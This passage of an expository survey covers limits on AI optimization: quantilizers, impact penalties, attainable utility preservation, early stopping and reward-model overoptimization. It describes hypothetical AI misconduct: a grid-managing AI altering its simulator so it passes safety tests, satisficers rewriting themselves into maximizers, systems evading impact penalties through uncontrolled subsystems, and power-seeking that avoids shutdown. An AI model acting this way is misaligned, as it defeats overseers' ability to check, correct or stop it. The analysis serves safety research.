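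### Goals that misjudge particular outcomes

A third kind of error is to get most outcomes right and a few wrong. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, an AI sets two switches and correctly rates three of the four outcomes, but gives a crash the top rating. They prove how often an AI can misrate outcomes before such a goal becomes possible.

The requirement is looser if some outcomes are perfect. Suppose people give the top rating of 1 to letting both trains go straight. The AI then has to make at least two mistakes to be certain to cause a crash. It has to overrate the crash and underrate the perfect outcome, because otherwise the two would tie. In general, the number of mistakes has to exceed the number of perfect outcomes.

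Below that number, the AI can still do harm, because Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic only if every way of optimizing it ends in the worst outcome. If the AI rates both the perfect outcome and the crash 1, and both start out equally likely, strong optimization still leads to a crash half the time. With 100,000 perfect outcomes and one overrated crash, the chance is about one in 100,000. Having many good outcomes to choose from therefore makes a goal much safer, though not completely safe.

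For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that no check on the rate and size of errors is strict enough. They take an accurate goal and add a spike at the worst possible state. The spike is so thin that tests almost never find it, but a strong enough optimizer will.

None of these theorems shows that training would produce a disastrous goal, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the one with the spike is not particularly natural. They suggest estimating the risk by assuming that training favours simple goals. But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the goals, and nobody knows which language would match a real training process.

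As a rough illustration, suppose a junction has 20 switches and about a million possible outcomes, and people rate none of them above 0.9. The AI misrates one outcome in 1,000, chosen at random, and gives each of these a random rating between 0 and 1. About 1,000 ratings are then wrong, and about 100 of those are above 0.9, so the outcome the AI rates highest is almost certainly a misrated one. Because the errors are random, this outcome is on average no better or worse than one picked at random, so strong optimization gains nothing from the ratings the AI got right.

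If the AI were instead a quantilizer that chose at random from its top 1% of outcomes, it would be choosing among about 10,000, and at most a tenth of them could have wrong ratings. The goal would therefore be fairly reliable for a quantilizer, even though it is nearly useless to a maximizer.

Real errors are not random, and some natural ones do more damage than random ones would. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach either an instrumental goal, which is useful only because it leads to something else, or a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake. Suppose reaching the terminal goal earns a reward of 100, but the system must then spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for each step at the instrumental goal, the system earns an average of 5 per step by staying there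 and only about 0.1 by pursuing the terminal goal, so it never does what people wanted.

This is an easy mistake to make, because people approve of progress towards a goal as well as of reaching it. A rater who rewards an assistant for gathering evidence could teach it to keep gathering evidence forever. Such errors make it harder to dismiss the theorems of Cross and colleagues as being only about strange goals, although the theorems do not show how common these errors are.

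### How much a safe goal has to specify

If strong optimization of a slightly wrong goal can amount to picking an outcome blindly, the danger depends on what most outcomes are like. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a theory on this point. In its model, a designer gives an agent a goal that ranks outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and acts to bring about the outcomes ranked highest. The true value of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

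Marklund and colleagues compare a humanoid robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will rearrange the world to suit its goal, and hardly any such arrangement is good for people. The researchers call a result catastrophic if its average value is below a safety threshold between these two cases.

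An AI that manages an electricity grid could cause this kind of catastrophe. Suppose its goal rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the AI raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could rule out both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

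They measure how much a goal specifies in bits of information about what people want. Their main theorem states that a goal can avoid catastrophe only if

bits ≥ (1/a) × [T log2(T/B) + (1 − T) log2((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

Here *T* is the safety threshold. *B* is a baseline equal to the average value of optimizing a goal that contains no information about people's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that value. *a* is the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach, meaning the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

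A toy case explains the formula. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are good and worth 1, that the rest are worth 0, and that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. (In this simple case, *B* can be just the average value, 0.01.)

1. Give every outcome one of a million labels at random.
2. Have the designer write a goal that ranks all the outcomes.
3. Draw one label at random, and make only the outcomes with that label attainable.
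4. Let the agent bring about the attainable outcome that its goal ranks highest.

The designer does not know which label will come up, so the goal must have a good first choice for many different labels. A random goal has a good first choice for 1% of them. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the goal must have one for half of them, which takes at least 0.5 × log2(50) + 0.5 × log2(0.505), or about 2.33 bits per label. For a million labels, that is about 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is usually less than the size of a phone photo.

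Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they consider far more extreme numbers. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two quantities.

| Baseline *B* | Attainability *a* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 291 megabytes |
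| 2^(−16 trillion) | One in a million | About a million terabytes |

For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs. They add that a goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. That corresponds to the last row or worse, where people's preferences would have to determine about 16 trillion yes-or-no features of the record. This estimate seems far too high, because most details of a log, such as the exact time of each entry, make no difference to anyone.

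The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, a painting robot could learn that people dislike it when it wrecks a car at noon and still not know whether they would dislike it at 12:05. Language models generalize better than this, at least in ordinary situations.

A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups whose members all have the same value. The agent knows which outcomes belong to each group, but the value of one group gives no information about the value of another. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the attainability of the easiest group to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, because a group is then no easier to reach than one of its members.

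That assumption suits narrow groups but not broad ones, because an agent can nearly always reach some member of a broad group. Suppose one group contains every outcome in which the system leaves things as they are. An agent could reach that group almost anywhere, so *a* would be close to 1 and the minimum would be about 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Switching itself off at once is a safe goal that takes very little to specify. The theorem concerns safety, so this goal counts even though it is useless. Designers of a useful system need groups that are broad, good and easy to recognize, such as "the car is pink and nothing else has changed".

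The bound is a minimum, so a goal that contains more information than the formula requires can still be catastrophic. The theorem also covers only goals that rank outcomes, so it does not apply to a system that learns to imitate people, or to the kind Turner proposes, whose values guide its search instead of being what the search maximizes.

### Why a little optimization can still help

Another theorem from Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' law, supports limiting optimization. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best strategies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is a goal that fits in those bits and a level of optimization pressure that together do better than the uninformed strategies. This holds as long as some of those strategies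 sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof uses a goal made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. When the pressure is very low, the noise cancels out on average, leaving the small true part. Suppose the goal contains a tenth of the true reward, and half the starting strategies are worth 1 and half are worth 0, so their average value is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25. A pressure of 0.1 then raises the average by about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.0025.

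The theorem therefore guarantees some improvement, but not necessarily a large one. It applies to some suitable goal, not to any goal designers might write, and it does not give the right level of optimization pressure. Optimizing a goal systematically opposed to people's wishes would do harm from the first step.

Marklund and colleagues recognize that limiting a system also limits what it can achieve, and suggest that designers keep updating the goal while the system works. The system could ask about unclear outcomes, and people could correct what they saw it doing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates can lead to the best possible state in their model. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use, and the system holds the rest constant. Neth objects that designers would have to measure every attribute and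 how much it matters, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

### When errors depend on quality

A KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues also proved that more optimization keeps improving the true result if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. That would be good news for language models, since the reward models the researchers tested looked mostly light-tailed.

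However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that training too hard against a reward model eventually makes responses worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. For example, the features that mislead the reward model may also be ones people dislike.

In one example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet optimization still stops working. Suppose the quality of responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly, except for random errors with variance 4 on those with quality between −1 and 1.

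Someone who keeps only responses with very high scores will get almost none of exceptional quality, because mediocre responses scored too high by mistake are far more common. As the required score rises, average quality levels off instead of rising indefinitely. (Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to 0, but it approaches 1, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to reach the required score.) So a reward model that is right on average may still be unsafe to optimize.

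Designers could prevent heavy-tailed errors by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading AI, whose overall result may depend mostly on a few enormous gains and losses. With capped rewards, the AI would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Calculating when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. The researchers used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they generated a true reward and an unrelated one, then blended the two to make ten proxies that ranged from accurate to badly wrong. They optimized each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward at each level.

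In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell as the system optimized a proxy for it harder. In the rest, it never fell, however hard the system optimized. This is evidence against the view that optimizing an imperfect goal hard enough always makes the true reward fall, although the percentage depends on the researchers' choice of environments and proxies. A proxy can also be poor without causing a fall, if the true reward levels off far below the best possible result.

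Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state and treat those frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction, and behaviour earns more of that reward the further it lies in that direction. The error in a proxy is the angle between its direction and the true reward's.

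As long as the system can move straight in the proxy's direction, the true reward also rises if the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the system reaches a side of the shape and has to slide along it. The proxy still rises, but because the system is now moving in a different direction, the true reward may fall.

Designers can therefore calculate a safe stopping point if they know the largest possible error. Suppose the true direction is within 40 degrees of the proxy's. If the first side turns the path 45 degrees from the proxy's direction, the true direction is at most 85 degrees from the path, so the system can safely continue. If the next side turns the path 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, the true direction could be 100 degrees from the path and the true reward might fall, so the system stops.

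This sometimes means stopping too soon. The true direction could also be only 20 degrees from the path along that second side, and then the system would have gained a great deal by continuing. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average.

The geometric rule locates a safe place to stop, which Maier and colleagues thought designers could not do in advance. Neth discusses a simpler strategy, in which people watch the results and stop when things get worse. This can fail because harm may take time to appear, and people may not notice it or know what caused it. The geometric rule avoids this weakness because it does not require people to observe the true reward during optimization.

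The designers need a complete map of the environment, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a language model working on the internet. They also need a reliable limit on the proxy's error. If they wrongly believed that the true direction was within 25 degrees of the proxy's, they would calculate a maximum angle of 85 degrees on the second side and let the system continue. If the error were actually 40 degrees, the system could then move steadily away from what they wanted while its score kept rising.

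## Whether a limit can be defined and kept without solving the value problem

Limiting optimization appeals to designers who cannot write down everything people want. It loses that appeal if defining the limit takes the same knowledge as defining the goal, or if a system that starts out limited can later remove the limit.

### Finding a safe base distribution

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected hidden harm to a multiple of the harm expected from its base distribution, so the system is only as safe as that distribution. Taylor and colleagues consider this dependence the main problem with quantilizers. An action drawn at random from the distribution has to be safe, and one drawn from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

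Meeting both requirements becomes harder as tasks become more difficult. Suppose one in ten human plans for painting a car would do the job well. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 can choose among those plans alone, and it makes any disaster at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If only one in a million human plans for curing a disease would work, *q* has to be about one in a million. To keep the chance of a disaster below 1%, designers then need a base distribution in which fewer than one plan in 100 million is disastrous. Testing could not establish this, because designers would have to carry out about 300 million plans without a disaster to be 95% confident, and each trial would risk causing one.

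Human behaviour is the usual candidate for a base distribution because it brings in human values without anyone having to write them down. Few people poison their neighbours, for example, so plans drawn from human behaviour rarely involve poisoning. Designers have to trust the conduct of the people whose behaviour they use, but they don't need a theory of what makes it acceptable. This advantage is smallest for the tasks where people most want help. *Mild optimization* points out that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if those outcomes are very improbable as things stand.

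A very accurate model of a person might predict almost with certainty which plan the person will choose, leaving a quantilizer nothing to select from. If the model is less accurate, the variety in its predictions may come from its own errors. One reply is that people could have chosen many other plans and overlooked most of them by chance, not because they judged them bad. Designers could therefore vary what the person starts out thinking about and collect the resulting plans. They would still have to decide which starting points to include, and people in an unusual state of mind may be less trustworthy.

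A generative model, such as a language model trained on human text, could also serve as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer built this way has little advantage over the model itself, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, picking from the top 10% raised the net value from 49 to 85 even though the hidden loss grew tenfold. But quantilizing is worthwhile only when disasters are rare enough in the base distribution, which may not hold for a model trained on all sorts of text, because some of that text comes from untrustworthy people.

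### What counts as an impact

An impact penalty tries to restrict a system without a trusted distribution of actions. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the objective

U = u − μR.

Here *u* is the system's score for the task, *R* measures how much the system changes the world, and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty for that change. Capping *u* prevents extraordinarily good performance on the task from outweighing the penalty for a large impact.

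The system has to measure change against a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the system never turned on. To make that world possible, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Taylor and colleagues describe the baseline as a null policy, which the system compares with the policy it is considering.

No comparison can cover every atom, because any action eventually rearranges atoms everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that the system's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. A system that took over the world would change a great many of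 them, so a takeover would count as a large impact without anyone having to specify what is bad about it. Another of their measures treats an impact as low if it is very hard to detect later. For example, someone who lived in 19th-century London and left no trace probably had little impact.

Designers probably could not choose the right facts to measure without considering what people value. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. By mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A measure that ranks these two effects sensibly has to give more weight to what people care about.

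Even a well-chosen list of facts for measuring impact does not separate the effects people want from those they don't. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has to build a house for its operator while keeping its impact low. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, and the impact penalty counts those changes whether or not the operator wants them.

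| Plan | Task score | Penalty for building | Penalty for what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the house and let the owner in | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Build the house and keep the owner out | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The system scores highest by building the house and keeping its owner out. It measures the changes correctly but doesn't account for the fact that the house was built to give the owner a new life there.

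Designers could exempt from the limit any effects that result from achieving the goal. Taylor and colleagues suggest using a causal model to identify these follow-on effects, but note that the exemption would be imperfect. If the goal is to build a house and the house collapses years later because of a bad design, the collapse is a follow-on effect that nobody wanted. Spending money on materials is not a follow-on effect, but the owner accepts it. They suggest that the system also ask its operator about such cases. The system would learn something about human values from the answers, though far less than a complete account.

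Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit one particular large effect. Suppose a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact system would not aim it, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. They propose two systems, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and one to calculate the vertical. Each measures its impact assuming the other is off. Under that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate changes little. With both systems on, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either system can observe that the other is running, and it works only for tasks that designers can divide this way.

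The choice of baseline raises similar problems, as Naiff and Goel explain. If the baseline is the world as it was when the system started, the system has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the system never acted, the system has a reason to cancel its own effects, including useful ones. A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing from now on, but for a self-driving car entering a bend, that baseline is a crash.

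### Penalizing changes in what a system can do

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, introduces attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the system's ability to achieve other goals. Designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect to earn from then on if it took action *a* in state *s* and afterwards pursued only that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Naiff and Goel give the penalty as

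Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Suppose a painting robot has three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Paint the car | 10 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Spill paint over the workshop | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Take over the paint factory | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0.8 |

Taking over the factory makes no goal harder to achieve, but it has the largest penalty because the formula counts gains as well as losses. The system therefore has a reason not to accumulate power.

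Turner found that this method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary rewards were random. It also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules generate elaborate patterns. Random rewards contain no information about what people want, so this is good evidence that a penalty can sometimes be useful without it. However, the evidence comes only from simulations. The penalty also measures what the system could still do, so the system is not penalized for harming people if the harm leaves its own options unchanged.

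Naiff and Goel argue that even if a measure of impact has to draw on human values, learning it should be easier than learning everything people value. The measure only needs to be accurate for low-impact actions, provided it steers the system away from the rest. It can also safely overestimate impact, though this makes the system less useful. Features that matter only indirectly can help. For example, the disappearance of the moon would be a good warning sign even to someone who didn't care about the moon. People also agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland high-impact. Where people disagree, a cautious system can use the highest estimate.

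By these arguments, a partial account of values seems enough to measure impact, but designers also have to choose the weight *μ*. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss starting with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system becomes useful. They warn that the system may go straight from useless to dangerous. Suppose a safe plan has a task score of 0.5 and a measured impact of 0.1, while a dangerous plan has a task score of 1 and, because of a flaw in the measure, an impact of only 0.15. When *μ* is 7, both plans are worse than doing nothing. When it is 6, the dangerous plan totals 0.1 and the safe one −0.1. Once *μ* falls below 5, the safe plan beats doing nothing, but the dangerous plan still has a higher total, so no setting makes the system choose the safe plan.

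### Hard optimization of the penalty

That flaw matters because the system searches for plans that combine a high task score with a low measured impact. An impact penalty changes what the system optimizes without reducing how hard it optimizes, and a slightly wrong penalty is another proxy. When designers add a term to the penalty to block one harmful plan, a strong search tends to find the nearest plan that the new term does not cover. A flawed penalty can even be worse than no penalty, as it was for the owner of the house, who could have moved in if there had been none.

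This is an argument for preferring mild optimization as a backup, but a mild optimizer can cause harm through negligence. For example, one painting a car might leave open cans of solvent beside a heater because its goal does not mention fires. A low-impact system would look for that kind of danger and try hard to avoid it.

Supporters of the argument consider negligence the more manageable problem. This view seems right when the system is powerful and the measure of impact is doubtful, because the system is not searching for accidents, which would make them more likely. It is less convincing for jobs where ordinary carelessness can be catastrophic, such as handling a dangerous virus. It is also hard to be confident that either approach prevents serious violations of people's preferences while those preferences remain unclear.

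### Whether a limited system stays limited

A limit also has to survive the system's own decisions. A system is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its way of deciding with another. *Mild optimization* observes that a satisficer is not reflectively stable. It will accept a plan to remain a satisficer, but it may also accept a plan to become a maximizer or build one, since either plan can pass its threshold.

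Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives a reason why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so putting a maximizer in charge does not normally lower the expected score. If the task needs a complicated strategy and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own code, the simplest way to reach its threshold may be to become a maximizer, which then finds the strategy.

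A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. The satisficer wants an expected score of at least nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine paperclips or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it first turns itself into a maximizer, it will hold out for ten, which raises its expected score to nine and meets its threshold.

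Another commenter replied that a satisficer able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself, though in this game it would then act just as a maximizer does. When the threshold is easy to reach, a satisficer has no reason to prefer either rewriting itself or staying as it is. Armstrong concludes that, without a very well-designed ban on such rewriting, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the satisficing rule permits the rewrite and occasionally requires it. How often a satisficer would rewrite itself depends on the threshold and on which plans it considers first.

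A ban on increasing optimization would be hard to write because a system can optimize harder without obviously rewriting itself. *Mild optimization* notes that at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. The system might also build something else to do its work, as a person might automate a boring job to save effort. Designers would therefore need a measure that includes the optimization done by anything the system builds. Nayebi's design for corrigible agents avoids this difficulty by assuming that new agents inherit the original objectives.

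A system that aims at a target has some protection against building a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. For example, a robot that has to buy 2.5 apples on average would fail if it built a machine that buys as many apples as possible. But the robot could still build a powerful machine to hit the target exactly.

A quantilizer has more protection. If one human plan in a billion creates an unrestricted maximizer, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will choose such a plan at most one time in ten million. The cost bound also covers whatever a newly built system does, since that harm is part of the cost of the plan that created it. This protection depends on such plans being rare among humans, and engineers write and run optimization software every day. If one in a thousand of their plans for a task launched a powerful optimizer, and those plans scored well, the quantilizer could choose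 one up to 10% of the time. Designers could instead restrict the base distribution to what people do through an interface that can't be used to alter or build AI systems, but this would also limit what the quantilizer could do.

Attainable utility preservation is more vulnerable because it penalizes a system for increasing its own abilities. Naiff and Goel explain that the system can sometimes evade this penalty by creating a second system that it does not control, which gathers the resources while the first system's abilities hardly change. Persuading a person to do the work can have the same effect. A measure based on facts about the world closes this loophole, because a change counts no matter who makes it. But the system still uses its own predictions to calculate the penalty, so it could make a large impact appear small by altering those predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge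 this risk and add that many systems with a low impact individually could have a large impact together.

### Repeated choices

A quantilizer can also depart from its base distribution without altering itself, because the increases in probability from repeated choices multiply, as they did with the ten valves. With *q* at 0.1, ten independent choices can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The next table shows the value of *q* needed to keep this factor at 100.

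| Number of choices | Largest factor when *q* is 0.1 | *q* that keeps the factor at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.995 |

Over 1,000 choices, the system could discard only the worst 0.5% of actions at each step, so it would do little more than imitate. The large factors matter only for harms that require a particular sequence of actions, not for separate harms that add up.

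Quantilal control, a generalization of quantilizers, uses this distinction. It treats a task as a finite set of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and assumes that each state has a hidden cost that adds up over time. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the system spends in state *s*, giving less weight to later steps, and let D(s) be the same share for the trusted policy. The system chooses the policy that maximizes

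average reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/D(s)),

where *η* is the weight on the hidden cost. Suppose the trusted policy spends 2% of its time handling solvent beside a river. A policy that spends 10% of its time there has a ratio of 5, however many steps it took to get there. If no other state has a higher ratio, the expected hidden cost is at most five times that of the trusted policy.

If future rewards lose a fixed proportion of their weight at each step, the best policy of this kind can base each choice on the current state alone. A computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing a long task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The difficulty is defining the states. If a leak requires one exact combination of valve settings, the state has to record the whole combination. Ten valves with two settings each have 1,024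 combinations, and 40 valves have about a trillion. So far, quantilal control therefore solves the problem only for tasks that designers can map completely, which excludes open-ended work in the world.

Another proposal is to quantilize over short periods and score each period by how good the user judges the result to be. In chess, the system would repeatedly find a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach. Over a whole game, it would play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted program. The system does not steer each short choice towards a distant goal of its own, so small departures have one less way to accumulate. However, the approach depends heavily on the user's judgement. Strong chess programs often make moves that people misjudge, and the same could happen in areas where mistakes are harder to detect.

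### Power-seeking without maximizing

A system might also try to keep its options open or avoid being switched off, even if it never becomes a maximizer. Turner proves that in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that does this. He then extends the result to a wide range of other decision procedures that he calls retargetable, meaning roughly that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. As the amount of power at stake increases, more of those settings produce this behavior.

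A toy example shows that a system need not be a maximizer to tend to avoid being switched off. Suppose it can reach ten final outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks them in random order. A maximizer avoids the off switch for 90% of goals. A satisficer that picks at random from the three highest-ranked outcomes also avoids it 90% of the time on average, because each outcome is equally likely to be among those three. Under either rule, most goals lead the system to stay on because nine of the ten outcomes require it.

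A quantilizer whose base distribution gives every outcome an equal chance would behave the same way. If the base distribution instead came from people who accept the off switch 999 times in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would avoid the switch at most 1% of the time. Turner's result therefore counts strongly against relying on a threshold alone, and less strongly against a limit tied to trusted behaviour. It also holds only for most settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

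### Imitators in new situations

A limit tied to trusted behaviour usually relies on a learned model of people. Cohen and colleagues proved that a system can stay fairly close to an ideal model of this kind and still adopt an extreme policy after an event that never appeared in the model's data. Their proof depends on how the model handles rival hypotheses about people's behaviour.

For any such hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The ideal learner halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, so if the second description is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No amount of data from before the event can change that ratio, because the two hypotheses agree until then. The system can therefore switch to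 the extreme policy while adding about 20 bits of divergence. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 that chose once for the whole task would follow such an improbable policy at most about once in 10,000 tasks.

More training data helps little because, although it will include some simple events that had never happened before, other simple events will still be missing. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

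Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory with an open language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a second system played a teacher that earned reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student responded with empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, because once both sides were silent, the original model also gave continued silence a high probability.

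With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat system's in about 85% of cases and to the 20-nat system's in about 89%. Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent under the smaller limit and became more frequent under the larger one. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a system behaves like its reference.

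The experiment supports the claim that a system can steer an imitator into simple, non-human behaviour with only a small divergence from the imitator. It does not confirm the theory's further claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple, because silence would be simple whatever reward it earned. The theorem concerns an ideal learner that no computer can run, and it proves that a dangerous policy exists, not that training would find it. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a small divergence as proof of safety, but it is not a prediction that current systems will switch to such a policy.

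Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Wait | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Delete the backups | 0% | 2% | 0% |

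The last column adds up to 90%, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL limit then rules out anything the person would never do. Requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

This would restore the protection that ordinary imitation loses, without requiring a written account of human values. But calculating the pessimistic probabilities exactly is infeasible, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no reliable approximation. They suggest that a group of models might be used in place of the set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit the hypothesis that matters. The method also excludes only actions the demonstrators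 would never take, so designers would still need demonstrators they could trust never to do what the limit is meant to prevent.

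## What experiments on language models show

Developers of language models already use simple limits on optimization, such as the KL penalty and early stopping, and researchers have measured how well these and newer limits prevent reward hacking. This requires a true objective that researchers can score but that the model does not receive as its reward. Most experiments create one by hiding part of the reward or by treating a larger model's judgements as the truth.

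### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy model and tracked the gold score. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

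With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in the gold score closely followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* is how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The table uses invented values of 0.8 for *α* and 0.16 for *β*.

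| Number of answers N | Divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.93 |

The researchers chose this form using runs with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model learned almost nothing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training once on four times as many did. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. In this experiment, a better objective raised the gold score at a given divergence, while the limit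 on optimization only determined how far training went.

Reinforcement learning also diverged much further from the original model than best-of-N did to reach the same gold score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that distance from the original model can't be used to rank methods by risk, because a small change can make the model exploit an error close to its usual behaviour, and a large change may lead to behaviour that the proxy scores correctly.

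### What researchers have found since

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews work since 2022 and reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. In methods that do use a reward model, retraining it on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses when developers use them to train another model.

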